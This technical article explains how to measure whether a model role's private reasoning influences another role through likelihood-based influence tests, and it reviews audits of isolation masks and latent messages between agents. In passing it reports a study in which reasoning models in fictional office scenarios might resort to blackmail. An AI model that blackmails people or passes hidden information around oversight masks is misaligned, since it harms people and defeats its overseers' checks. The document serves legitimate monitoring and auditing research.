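Averaging the donors' probabilities before taking the logarithm removes the lautum part. In the binary example, the average probability of either target value is 0.5, and comparing the natural score with the logarithm of 0.5 gives 0.368. The influence reward that Jaques and colleagues used for game-playing agents also averages over the alternative messages inside the KL divergence. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) uses the general relation in a proof: mutual information is the mean KL divergence from each conditional distribution to their mixture, which is never more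 than the mean divergence between pairs.

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to added statements such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz." A statement's persuasion score is the KL divergence between the model's answer distribution with that statement and its answer distribution averaged over all statements. The mean of these scores is the mutual information between statement and answer, given the question. To reduce computation, the paper approximates the answer by its first token. The scores were only partly related to behaviour. Statements that led the model to repeat their answer had significantly higher scores than the others for 59% of open questions, but for only 34% of yes-no questions.

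With a finite set of blocks, the average also depends on whether it includes the original. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) shows that, in expectation, including the original gives a lower bound on mutual information and leaving it out gives an upper bound, so computing both brackets the true value.

The average over N blocks includes the target's probability after the original block, so it is never less than 1/N of that probability. The log-ratio, and therefore the lower bound, can't exceed log N, which is about 3 nats for 20 blocks. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of estimate to measure how much a small model's summary retains of a long document before a larger model reads it. On a set of patient records, the estimates for the largest Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 summarisers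 levelled off at the maximum, so the method could no longer measure how much more information a better summary carried. The study mostly used a separate model to score the summaries, because small models sometimes gave high likelihoods to nonsense.

### Conditioning on the context and public text

In a real test, the context and public text differ from case to case. The decomposition still holds within each case, provided that the donor comes from the distribution of private blocks given that same context and that same public text. Averaging over cases then gives the conditional versions of the two quantities:

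$$\mathbb{E}[D] = I(X;T \mid \text{context}, P) + L(X;T \mid \text{context}, P)$$

This measures what the private block adds to the prediction of the target once the question and the public statement are known.

Generating a new private block from the same question is not quite enough. In the bus-ticket example, a block that concludes that four singles are cheaper would rarely lead to "Buy the day pass". By Bayes' rule, the right distribution is

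$$p(x' \mid \text{context}, P) \propto p(x' \mid \text{context})\; p(P \mid \text{context}, x')$$

so a researcher could generate many blocks from the question and weight each by the probability it gives to the public text. Most of the weight would go to blocks that favour the pass, many of them because it is cheaper. Swapping one such block for another might barely change the probability of "cheaper", even if the verifier were picking up the price comparison.

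Lorup takes donors from other samples, which usually means from other problems. Such donors don't follow the required distribution. If they follow some distribution ρ instead, the average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = I(X;T \mid \text{context}, P) + \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \rho}\big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(T \mid \text{context}, P) \,\|\, p(T \mid \text{context}, x', P)\big)\big]$$

The second term depends on how badly the donors disrupt the model's predictions, and it can be large even when the first is zero. Suppose the verifier outputs "yes" with probability 0.9 after every private block that fits the question and the public statement, but a donor block about boiling eggs lowers this to 0.5. The average delta is 0.368 nats, the same as the mutual information in the binary example, but here the mutual information is zero because the choice among the fitting blocks makes no difference. The average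 is still an upper bound on the mutual information, but it can't be read as the amount.

### The share of positive deltas

The influence rate ignores the size of each delta, so at a threshold of zero it has no fixed relation to the strength of the influence. The table shows some cases with a two-valued target and a donor that always differs from the original.

| Situation | Positive deltas | Average total delta (nats) |
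|---|---|---|
| No path from the block to the target | 0% | 0 |
| Symmetric noise only | 50% | 0 |
| Probability of 1 is 0.52 or 0.48, depending on the block | 52% | 0.003 |
| Probability of 1 is 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the block | 90% | 1.76 |
| Probability of 1 is 0.3 after the original, 0.05 after the donor | 30% | 0.32 |

If no path exists and the computation is deterministic, the two scores are identical and no delta is positive. When Lorup blocked the path from private to public text, all 13,734 deltas were exactly zero. But if small numerical differences between runs push scores up and down equally often, about 50% of deltas are positive even without any influence.

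A weak effect is hard to distinguish from this kind of noise. Having an 80% chance of detecting a share of 52% against a baseline of 50% takes about 4,900 independent cases at the usual 5% significance level. Similarly, if the total delta for a long target is the sum of many small independent shifts, it roughly follows a normal distribution whose variance is twice its mean. An average of 0.1 nats gives about 59% positive deltas, and an average of 1 nat gives about 76%.

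The share can also fall below 50% when the influence is substantial, as the last row of the table shows. There, the original block makes an unusual reply six times as likely, but the model still writes the usual one 70% of the time. Each of those cases has a small negative delta. A rate like the 54.4% that Lorup reports for the system without a mask is therefore hard to interpret without a control rate and the sizes of the deltas. A threshold above zero, such as Lorup's 0.05, removes small noise but also weak effects.

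### Usable information

Mutual information does not depend on how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who can't break the code.

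Their alternative starts from a set V of allowed prediction models. The usable information from X to Y, also called V-information, is the drop in the lowest average NLL that any model in the set can reach once it sees X:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log f[\varnothing](y)] - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log f[x](y)]$$

Here ∅ means that the model gets no input from X. If V contains every possible model, this quantity equals mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that the amount of usable information is smaller when V is limited.

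An influence test that removes the block and scores a gold answer is a rough version of this comparison, with one fixed language model in place of both minima. Fernandes and colleagues similarly note that the measure CXMI extends would equal true mutual information only if the models captured the real probabilities perfectly. With a fixed model, the average can also be negative. Xu and colleagues' proof that it is never negative requires the best model in a set that always allows a model to ignore X, and a language model can't be relied on to ignore a distracting block. Even with the best model, the value for a single case can be negative, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets as a sign that the model would predict better by ignoring the input.

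If the scored model wrote the target itself, however, its probabilities are the true ones for that system, and the mutual information between block and reply is exact. But it still measures only what this model extracted from the block. If the private block contained the fare comparison in a cipher the verifier couldn't read, the comparison would have no effect on the reply, though a stronger verifier might give a large delta with the same block.

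Computation can also create usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information. Decrypting a message adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it makes the message far easier to use for prediction. Similarly, a short public summary may help a small verifier more than the long private calculation behind it, even though everything in the summary came from that calculation.

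## Choosing the text that replaces the original

Every influence delta depends on the substitute as well as on the original block. In any one case, the score under the natural prefix is the same whatever the researcher swaps in. With two substitutes, X′ and X″, it therefore cancels out of the difference between their deltas:

$$\Delta_{X'} - \Delta_{X''} = \ell([\text{context}, X', P], T) - \ell([\text{context}, X'', P], T)$$

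The original block X doesn't appear on the right-hand side. A researcher can double the measured influence just by choosing a different substitute.

In the bus-ticket example, suppose again that a swap changes only the probability of "cheaper", which is 0.5 after the original block. The results below for six substitutes are invented but plausible.

| Substitute for the private block | Probability of "cheaper" | Total delta (nats) |
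|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the original | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| The verifier's own calculation | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| A comparison of museum tickets | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| Instructions for boiling eggs | 0.05 | 2.30 |
| Random tokens | 0.01 | 3.91 |

All six deltas are correct, but they measure different things.

### What each substitute removes and adds

Deleting the block removes its content but also changes the format, so a model that has always had private reasoning before a public statement may predict the target worse simply because the format is unusual. Random tokens keep the block's length but are unlike almost anything in the model's training data. A donor block has the right format and style but adds its own content.

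A paraphrase is a useful control because it keeps the content and changes the wording. If a paraphrase shifts the score nearly as much as a donor does, the target probably depends less on the block's meaning than on its wording or on the disruption that any swap causes. The control can fail if the paraphrase drops a detail or introduces another model's style.

A replacement block that the receiver generates itself contains whatever the receiver could have worked out alone, so the delta measures what the upstream component added beyond that. The delta can therefore be small even when the receiver relied on the original block. For example, a verifier that can compare two fares itself would show a small delta even if it had relied entirely on the proposer's comparison.

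In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested the same system, LatentMAS, in which one agent passes another its key-value cache. This cache holds the vectors that attention reads at each position in each layer, so the receiver can use the sender's processing without reading any text. They replaced the real message with one from a different question, with zeros, or with random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the original. They measured accuracy instead of likelihood, using 500 questions and five runs per setting.

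| Model and task | Real message | Other question's message | Zeros | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, school maths (GSM8K) | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, medical exams (MedQA) | 75.2% | 74.8% | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 88.3% | 88.1% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, school maths (GSM8K) | 79.2% | 80.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

On the medical questions, zeroing the message lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but substituting a message about a different patient lowered it by only 0.4. Most of the loss from zeroing therefore came from not having a well-formed message, so it isn't strong evidence that the receiver used the content. The effect of zeroing also varied widely between models, from a gain of 7.5 points for the smallest to a near-total collapse for Mistral-Nemo. Random numbers destroyed accuracy in every case, which shows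 only that the receiver can't work with a corrupted cache.

The researchers made the mismatched messages by shuffling the real messages within each batch, so both settings used the same set of messages and only their pairing with questions changed. A difference between the settings therefore can't come from the replacement messages being longer or stranger on average. Shuffling also uses each message as a replacement exactly once, which prevents a few odd messages from being reused many times and dominating the result.

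A donor can, however, bias the receiver's answers. In a second experiment, the receiver could not answer without the message. The sender saw four invented names, each paired with an invented seven-letter word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the real message. With a list in the same format that couldn't be used to answer the question, it scored about 24%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With another question's list it scored only 11%, because about 64% of the time it chose the option that would have been right for the donor's question.

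The real message was therefore worth 76 points compared with the uninformative list and 89 points compared with the donor. The extra 13 points come from the donor's misleading content. A likelihood test has the same problem, because a donor that points to a different answer lowers the probability of the observed answer more than uninformative text would.

Even a swap that removes nothing useful will change some answers. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied receiver models that could answer multiple-choice questions alone or with a message from another model. Researchers sometimes judge such messages using an oracle, which gets a question right if any version of the system does. If the oracle does much better than the receiver alone, the messages seem to contain something useful.

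To test this, Li and colleagues gave the receiver either a message written for another question or the same question with its answer options rotated by one place. Neither gives the receiver any information about the answer. The researchers matched these controls to the real messages on how often they changed answers, and the controls still reproduced a median of 76% of the oracle's gain over the receiver alone. An influence rate therefore needs to be compared with the rate for a swap that shouldn't matter. The researchers caution that the ratio doesn't measure how much of the real gain came from content.

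### Donors of a different length

A donor can also change the score through its length. Many language models use rotary position encoding, usually shortened to RoPE, to represent where each token is. To decide how much position i should draw on position j, attention compares a query vector q from position i with a key vector k from position j. Before the comparison, RoPE splits each vector into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to its token's position. For one pair that turns by θ per token, the comparison gives

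$$(R_{i\theta}\, q)^\top (R_{j\theta}\, k) = q^\top R_{(j-i)\theta}\, k$$

where R stands for a rotation by the angle in its subscript. The result depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on where they are in the text.

Suppose a 140-token donor replaces a 40-token private block. The public statement and the verifier's reply both move 100 positions later, so the distance between them stays the same, but the reply is now 100 tokens further from the question, which contains the two fares. Suppose also that one pair of coordinates turns by 0.01 radians per token, and that the rotated query and key originally pointed in the same direction. They are now one radian apart, and their dot product falls to 54% of its previous value, although neither the question nor the reply has changed. Other pairs turn at different speeds, so the combined effect on the target's likelihood is hard to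 predict.

This can happen even if a mask completely hides the private block from the target. Deletion always shifts the later tokens, because an empty block is shorter than any real one. Researchers can avoid the shift by using donors with the same number of tokens as the original block, or by masking the original block while leaving its positions occupied. In the audit by Cheng and colleagues, all the substitutes had the same length as the real message.

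Lorup found the problem in the system with a proposer, A, and a verifier, B. In the first run, replacing the proposer's private block gave a positive delta for the verifier's text in 22.2% of cases, even though the mask hid the private tokens. The largest deltas came from donors that differed a lot in length from the original, and many of these donors were on unrelated topics. Lorup then repeated the test with donors of exactly the same length as the original.

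| Direction | Influence rate before length matching | Influence rate after length matching |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer to verifier (A-to-B) | 22.2% | 25.3% |
| Verifier to proposer (B-to-A) | 5.1% | 2.0% |

The A-to-B rate didn't fall, so the difference in length can't explain it. The B-to-A rate did fall, as we would expect if position had caused some of those cases. But both changes are small and could easily be chance. The second run had 99 valid traces, and if the first had the same number, A-to-B rose from 22 cases to 25 and B-to-A fell from 5 to 2.

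The confound may still have inflated some deltas without changing how many were positive. It is unclear how much of the largest deltas came from length, since the donors that produced them often also came from a different subject area. Matching donors by length removes the position effect but doesn't make them relevant to the question.

### An audit of messages between agents

Zhang and Emu's audit of LatentMAS used several substitutes to split a message's effect into parts. The receiver got either the sender's real message, no message, a message the sender produced for another problem in the same benchmark, or a message the receiver itself generated from the current problem. The messages from other problems were roughly as long as the real ones, and the self-generated messages used the same amount of computation.

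Write U for the receiver's accuracy in each setting. The total effect of the real message then splits exactly into two parts:

$$U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{other}})$$

The first part is the effect of receiving a message about a different problem, and the second is the value of content about the right problem. For each problem and run, the researchers used four messages from other problems and averaged the results. The table gives the effects in percentage points. MATH-500 consists of competition maths problems.

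| Benchmark and model | Problems × runs | Total effect | Other problem's message | Example-specific content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
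| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

The message had almost no total effect on Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K because two larger effects nearly cancelled. A message about another problem reduced accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content recovered 5.17 of them. The 95% confidence intervals for both effects excluded zero. Comparing only the real message with no message would not have separated these effects.

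Both estimates changed sign with the larger model. The change is hard to interpret because there were only 60 problems, and the total effect of +1.67 points is two more correct answers in 120 attempts. On MATH-500, the larger model kept most of its 10-point gain when the message was about the wrong problem, and the interval for the effect of example-specific content included zero.

For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the sender's message did 2 points worse than one the receiver generated itself, although the interval included zero. The content was useful there, but there was no sign that it had to come from another agent. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the sender's message did 10 points better than the receiver's own, with an interval from 2.5 to 20 points. It also did 10 points better than no message, so the receiver's own message did no better than no message on average. Even a message from the sender about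 the wrong problem did about 8 points better than the receiver's own message about the right one.

Cheng and colleagues made the same comparison between real and mismatched messages with many more GSM8K questions. The right content added 1.5 points for Qwen3-4B (90% interval 1.1 to 2.0) and nothing for Qwen3-8B (−1.0 to +1.0). The effect for the smaller model was still positive, but less than a third of its earlier size. The questions came from GSM8K's training split, which the models may have memorised. However, when the researchers repeated the test for Qwen3-8B on the official test split, the difference was still close to zero, at −0.6 points.

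Zhang and Emu also measured how much the substitutes changed the receiver's predicted probabilities, and found that the size of the change did not determine whether the message helped. Some runs on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge had large shifts at the first token but no gain in accuracy, and some runs on MATH-500 had gains despite very small shifts. First-token shifts are limited evidence here, because the receiver reasoned at length before answering and such reasoning often opens with a stock phrase. Even so, showing that a message was useful requires measuring accuracy separately from likelihood.

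### Donors that contradict the public text

A donor from another problem can contradict the text that follows it. Suppose the donor block contains the conclusion that four singles are cheaper, but the public statement still says "Buy the day pass". The statement then looks like a mistake, so the model may assign more probability to an objection from the verifier and less to "Yes", even if the verifier never used private information about prices. The delta would include the effect of this contradiction as well as any loss of information.

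Contradictions don't always cause this kind of disruption. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with the invented names, but also gave the receiver the correct list as visible text. With a mismatched cache in place, it still answered all 1,500 questions correctly. The answer's probability could have fallen without affecting this score, because with the sampling settings they used, the program would always pick a one-token answer that had probability 0.9. A fall from 0.999 to 0.9 would leave the score unchanged but produce a delta of 0.10 nats, twice Lorup's later threshold.

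In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence on how models respond to text that doesn't fit. They distinguish on-policy edits, which the model could plausibly have written at that point, from off-policy edits, which it would not have written. They studied reasoning models in fictional office scenarios where the model might turn to blackmail or whistleblowing. To discourage these actions, they inserted sentences into the models' reasoning, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

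The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. They then compared the 128 characters before the insertion with the 128 characters after it, to see whether the model had ignored the sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan. They later ran the same comparison on maths problems. The table shows how often the sentence had no local effect.

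| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Generated at that point (on-policy) | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the office scenarios, the models ignored 14% to 28% of off-policy sentences but only 7% to 11% of on-policy ones. The off-policy sentences also had little effect on the final decision, while some on-policy ones eliminated blackmail. Using log-probabilities to help choose the sentences didn't remove the difference, so a high likelihood alone may not make a donor fit naturally.

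A donor block most resembles sentences that the same model wrote in a different context. If a model tends to ignore these sentences, the donor acts more like an empty block, and the delta moves towards the removal delta. This could make the measured influence smaller, whereas a drop in likelihood caused by a contradiction would make it larger. In the maths results, by contrast, models ignored on-policy sentences most often, so the right correction may depend on the task.

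These experiments measured generated behaviour, not likelihood. A model can continue with the same plan and still give each word of the continuation a different probability. The results are a reason to worry about off-policy donors, but they don't show how large the error in an influence delta would be.

One remedy is the weighting by Bayes' rule described earlier, which favours private blocks that could have led to the same public text. A check that needs less computation is to look at which tokens account for the delta. In the bus-ticket example, losing the price comparison should mostly affect "cheaper", while a contradiction should also affect "Yes". Researchers could also compare donors that agree with the public statement with donors that don't. Lorup leaves controls for the donor's subject area and similarity in meaning to future work, so surprise may account for part of the A-to-B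 effect.

### Checking the test itself

An influence test can also go wrong because of a programming error. Zhang and Emu used several checks with known answers:

- Replacing a message with itself must give a difference of zero. A nonzero result could mean, for example, that the program splits the substitute into tokens differently from the original.
- Swapping messages while a mask hides them from the receiver must give no more than the numerical floor, which is the difference that rounding alone can cause. A larger result means that the swap affects the receiver by some other route. A donor of the wrong length would fail this check, because the mask doesn't undo the shift in position.
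- Repeating an identical run shows how large the numerical floor is.

They also used a kind of activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run into another. They started with a message from another problem and restored parts of the original. Restoring every part had to recover the full effect.

A program that never inserts the substitute would pass the first three checks, because all its differences would be zero. Researchers therefore also need a case where the message has to matter, such as the test with the invented names, where the receiver can get the answer only from the message. This test let Cheng and colleagues treat a difference near zero on ordinary benchmarks as a real result rather than a sign of a broken test.

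Another check is to replace the message gradually. In *LatBridge*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced increasing proportions of the internal vectors passed to a receiving model, and the model's accuracy fell steadily on both tasks. A steady decline is harder to explain by a single faulty step than one before-and-after difference is.

### How large the numerical noise is

Identical runs can give different probabilities because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1.0 one at a time gives 1.0, because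 each sum rounds back down.

A forward pass contains a huge number of such sums. The order of addition can depend on the type and number of processors and on the batch, the set of texts processed together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites Thinking Machines Lab, which identified this dependence on the batch as a main reason language-model services give varying outputs. Scoring the two prefixes in different batches could therefore, alone, produce a nonzero delta in an influence test.

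Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The probability of the most likely token typically had a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.006 in BF16 and 0.0003 to 0.0009 in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps. With 32-bit numbers, the results were nearly reproducible.

Dividing the change in probability by the probability itself converts these figures to nats. For a token with probability 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.004 is about 0.008 nats. A delta compares two runs, which raises this to about 0.011. If the errors at different tokens were independent, averaging over a 50-token target would reduce it to about 0.0016 nats per token. Real errors are probably somewhat correlated, since later tokens depend on the same hidden states, but Lorup's threshold of 0.05 leaves plenty of room for noise, unlike a threshold of zero.

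Single tokens can vary much more. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs of the same model gave the word "know" probabilities of 49.75% and 46.64%, a difference of 0.065 nats. The example is unusual because they chose a point where the two runs then produced different words, but it shows that rounding alone could push a one-token target over the 0.05 threshold.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times in BF16 alongside varying sets of other prompts and recorded the ten most likely tokens at each position. For about 90% of these tokens, the highest and lowest probabilities across the runs differed by less than 0.01%, while for roughly 1% the gap reached 5%. The variation grew with batch size. It occurred mostly in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and was very small near 0 and 1.

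The small variation near 0 is misleading for a test based on log-probabilities. A model first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. For a token with logit z and probability p,

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

so the log-probability of a very unlikely token changes by almost as much as its logit. If rounding moves a probability from 0.00100 to 0.00102, the change looks negligible, but it is 0.02 nats. Noise in an influence delta is therefore likely to be largest at improbable tokens, which also contribute most to the NLL.

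Researchers can reduce the noise by scoring both prefixes on the same hardware with the same batch size, or by computing in 32-bit precision. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues store the model's weights in 16 bits but do all the arithmetic in 32. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes specialised software that gives exactly the same output whatever else is in the batch, though deterministic methods tend to be slower.

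## Measuring influence between private reasoning roles

In May 2026, Lorup used the influence delta to find out whether a verifier's text depended on a proposer's private reasoning. Three simpler tests had already failed, and the reasons they failed help explain what the likelihood test measures.

### The system and the three explanations

In the experiment, a language model with seven billion parameters played both the proposer, A, and the verifier, B. In each role, the model reasoned privately before writing its public text. In the masked version, an attention mask stopped each role from attending to the other's private tokens. An unmasked version was the baseline.

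As in the bus-ticket example, B's text can match A's private reasoning through independent derivation, direct access to the private tokens, or indirect influence through the public statement. If the donor block had no side effects, swapping A's private block would give these results:

| Explanation | Delta without the mask | Delta with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Independent derivation | Zero | Zero |
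| Direct access to private tokens | Positive | Zero |
| Indirect influence through public speech | Positive | Positive |

Only direct access breaks the rule the mask is supposed to enforce. Indirect influence may be what the designers want, since a public statement is normally meant to pass on the result of some reasoning. But this influence could be a problem if they want the verifier to check the proposer's work independently.

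### Searching for shared text

Lorup first looked for 4-grams (runs of four consecutive tokens) that appeared in both A's private reasoning and B's later text. This search gave a leakage figure of 84% on the masked model, where B couldn't attend to A's private tokens. Inspection showed that most of the overlap was independent derivation, because two roles working on the same problem tend to write the same formulas, technical terms, answer options and intermediate results.

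A corrected search ignored any run that also appeared in the question or in earlier public statements. It flagged 64% of cases on the unmasked model and 54% on the masked one. The correction can't remove a result that both roles calculate for themselves. In the bus-ticket example, "four singles cost 12 euros" appears in neither the question nor the public statement, so the search would still count it as leakage. The ten-point gap is also small. If each figure came from about 100 cases, the size of the pilot, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

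Overlap can also miss real exposure. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences whose second half a model could reproduce word for word from the first, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some had near-copies left in the data, which an exact search doesn't find. Others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting, so the model could continue them without having seen them. A broader filter that also removed partial matches reduced the figure to about 1%.

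### Planting strings

The third test put random strings or absurd claims into a private block and checked whether the other role repeated them. The repetition rate was 0% on both models. This result doesn't show that B lacked access, because the unmasked model had no role mask to hide the strings. Lorup's explanation is that models trained to follow instructions often ignore irrelevant nonsense even when they can see it.

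Likelihoods could make this test more sensitive. Researchers who study memorisation call a planted secret a canary, and they don't have to wait for the model to write it out. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) ranks the secret by likelihood among all the alternatives and turns the rank into a score, called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the true secret})$$

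*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) uses four-digit codes, so there are 10,000 candidates. A code that ranks first has an exposure of 13.3 bits, while a code ranked by chance has a median exposure of 1 bit. The ranking can reveal a slight preference for the true code even when the model never generates that code.

Schwarzschild and colleagues study what a model remembers from training, but the same measurement would work on a prefix. A researcher could put a code in A's private block, add the words "The code is" at a fixed point in B's text, and score all 10,000 possible continuations. If the true code kept ranking near the top, information about it must have reached B, whether or not B would ever mention it. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that models could copy a code that was visible in the input but failed to recall it once it was removed,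 even after many repetitions in training. The test therefore needs a new random code each time and a control with the code removed.

### The likelihood test

The influence test separated the two models much more clearly than the text searches had.

| Test | Unmasked model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw 4-gram overlap | Not run | 84% |
| Corrected overlap | 64% | 54% |
| Repetition of planted strings | 0% | 0% |
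| Influence rate | 54.4% | 13.6% |

The mean delta was 0.068 nats per token on the unmasked model and 0.022 on the masked one. A delta of 0.068 means that the original private block made each token of B's text about 7% more likely, as a geometric average, than the donor block did. These shifts are small per token but add up over a long text. At 0.068 nats per token, a 100-token target would be about 900 times as likely with the original block as with the donor block.

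A positive share of 54.4% at a threshold of zero is ambiguous on its own, but noise should have produced a share near 50% on the masked model too.

The threshold was also probably not zero. Lorup defines the influence rate as the share of deltas above zero, and only two of the 99 B-to-A deltas in the length-matched pilot counted as positive. Yet the mean of all 99 was +0.011 nats per token. If the other 97 were zero or negative, those two would have to average at least 0.54, which is more than the typical NLL of an entire target in the later control runs. The larger experiment used a threshold of 0.05 and found nearly the same rates and means for its first checkpoint, so the pilot probably used a similar threshold. If the unmasked rate of 54.4% was also calculated that way, it is much stronger evidence than it first appears.

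The masked rate of 13.6% combines an A-to-B rate of 25.3% with a B-to-A rate of 2.0%. Lorup doesn't break down the unmasked model's rate by direction or say whether the two models differed only in their masks. If their training also differed, that could explain some of the gap between 54.4% and 13.6%.

### Three checkpoints and 13,734 comparisons

The pilot had only about 100 usable cases, all from one checkpoint, a saved version of a model from some point in its training. Lorup then tested three masked checkpoints from the same line of training. Each checkpoint had five runs with different random seeds and 500 exchanges per run, for a total of 7,500 exchanges. Of these, 7,298 were valid, and they yielded 13,734 comparisons with donors of the right length. The table gives influence rates at a threshold of 0.05 nats per token, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

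| Checkpoint | A-to-B rate | B-to-A rate | A-to-B mean delta | B-to-A mean delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6% (21.9–25.4) | 2.3% (1.8–3.0) | 0.034 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 39.0% (37.0–41.0) | 7.0% (6.0–8.1) | 0.048 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 39.3% (37.3–41.3) | 6.9% (5.9–8.0) | 0.048 | 0.018 |

These intervals treat the comparisons as independent, but many share a seed, a task or a pool of donors. For checkpoint 1, an interval based on the five seed averages would be wider, from about 19% to 28%, but still far above the B-to-A rate. The A-to-B rate was also higher in all 15 combinations of checkpoint and seed, so the difference between directions is very unlikely to be due to chance.

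The difference is harder to interpret. B's private reasoning comes after A's first statement and can't influence it, so the B-to-A comparison replaces B's private block and scores A's next turn. In 82% to 95% of cases, depending on the checkpoint, the exchange ended before A had a next turn. In those cases, the program added a fixed linking text, had the model write a turn for A after the natural prefix, and scored that turn under both prefixes.

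A turn written after a standard linking text may be more formulaic than a natural one, which would leave less room for B's reasoning to affect it. The rate may also be low because A has already worked through the problem by its second turn and can read its own private reasoning. B starts with only the question and A's statement, so any trace of A's reasoning would help it more. Either explanation could produce the difference even if the mask worked equally well in both directions.

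### How unchanged words carry private content

The masked influence takes the same two-step route as in the pond-and-bank example. Suppose A's private calculation that four singles cost 12 euros comes before the public words "Buy the day pass". In the first layer, the position of "pass" attends to the calculation, which the mask allows because both blocks belong to A. In the second layer, B's text attends to "pass" and picks up some information about the calculation, which may make "cheaper" more likely.

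With X for the private block, the two steps are

$$h^{(1)}_{\text{pass}} = f(\text{"pass"}, X) \qquad h^{(2)}_{B} = g\big(\text{B's text so far},\; h^{(1)}_{\text{pass}}\big)$$

where h is a hidden state, the number in brackets is the layer, and f and g stand for the computations in those layers. X appears only in the first formula, but B's state depends on it through the second. The transfer doesn't have to happen in the first two layers. Private content can enter the public statement in any layer and move on to B in any later one, which gives 496 possible pairs of layers in a 32-layer model.

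We should expect almost any swap to make some difference. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one, ordinary random initialisation and training produce a standard transformer that gives any two different texts different hidden states at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same state. So if a text ends in "pass" and the private block before it changes, the hidden state at "pass" changes too. In principle, that state identifies the whole earlier text. The proof doesn't show that B uses this information, so the size of a difference is much more informative than its existence.

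Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CacheRepair*, give some idea of how large the effect can be. To save time, a system that answers questions from several retrieved passages can process each passage separately in advance and join the stored vectors later. The words are unchanged and the system corrects their positions, but the vectors for later passages contain no information from earlier ones. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, processing the passages separately changed the predictions for a fixed continuation by an average KL divergence of 1.73. The 14-billion-parameter model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.450 to 0.176 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from different passages. On another dataset it fell only from 0.731 to 0.675.

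The stored vectors differed most in the first eight tokens of each later passage. If the same holds for Lorup's system, a private block would particularly affect a short public statement right after it.

Hidden states can also carry specific content forward even when the words stay the same. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a vector for a concept such as "death" or "love" to the hidden states of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed a fixed first exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model in a new turn whether someone had injected a concept. When the prompt explained how this could work, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. Without the explanation, it rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%, a change that would be very hard to detect by sampling answers.

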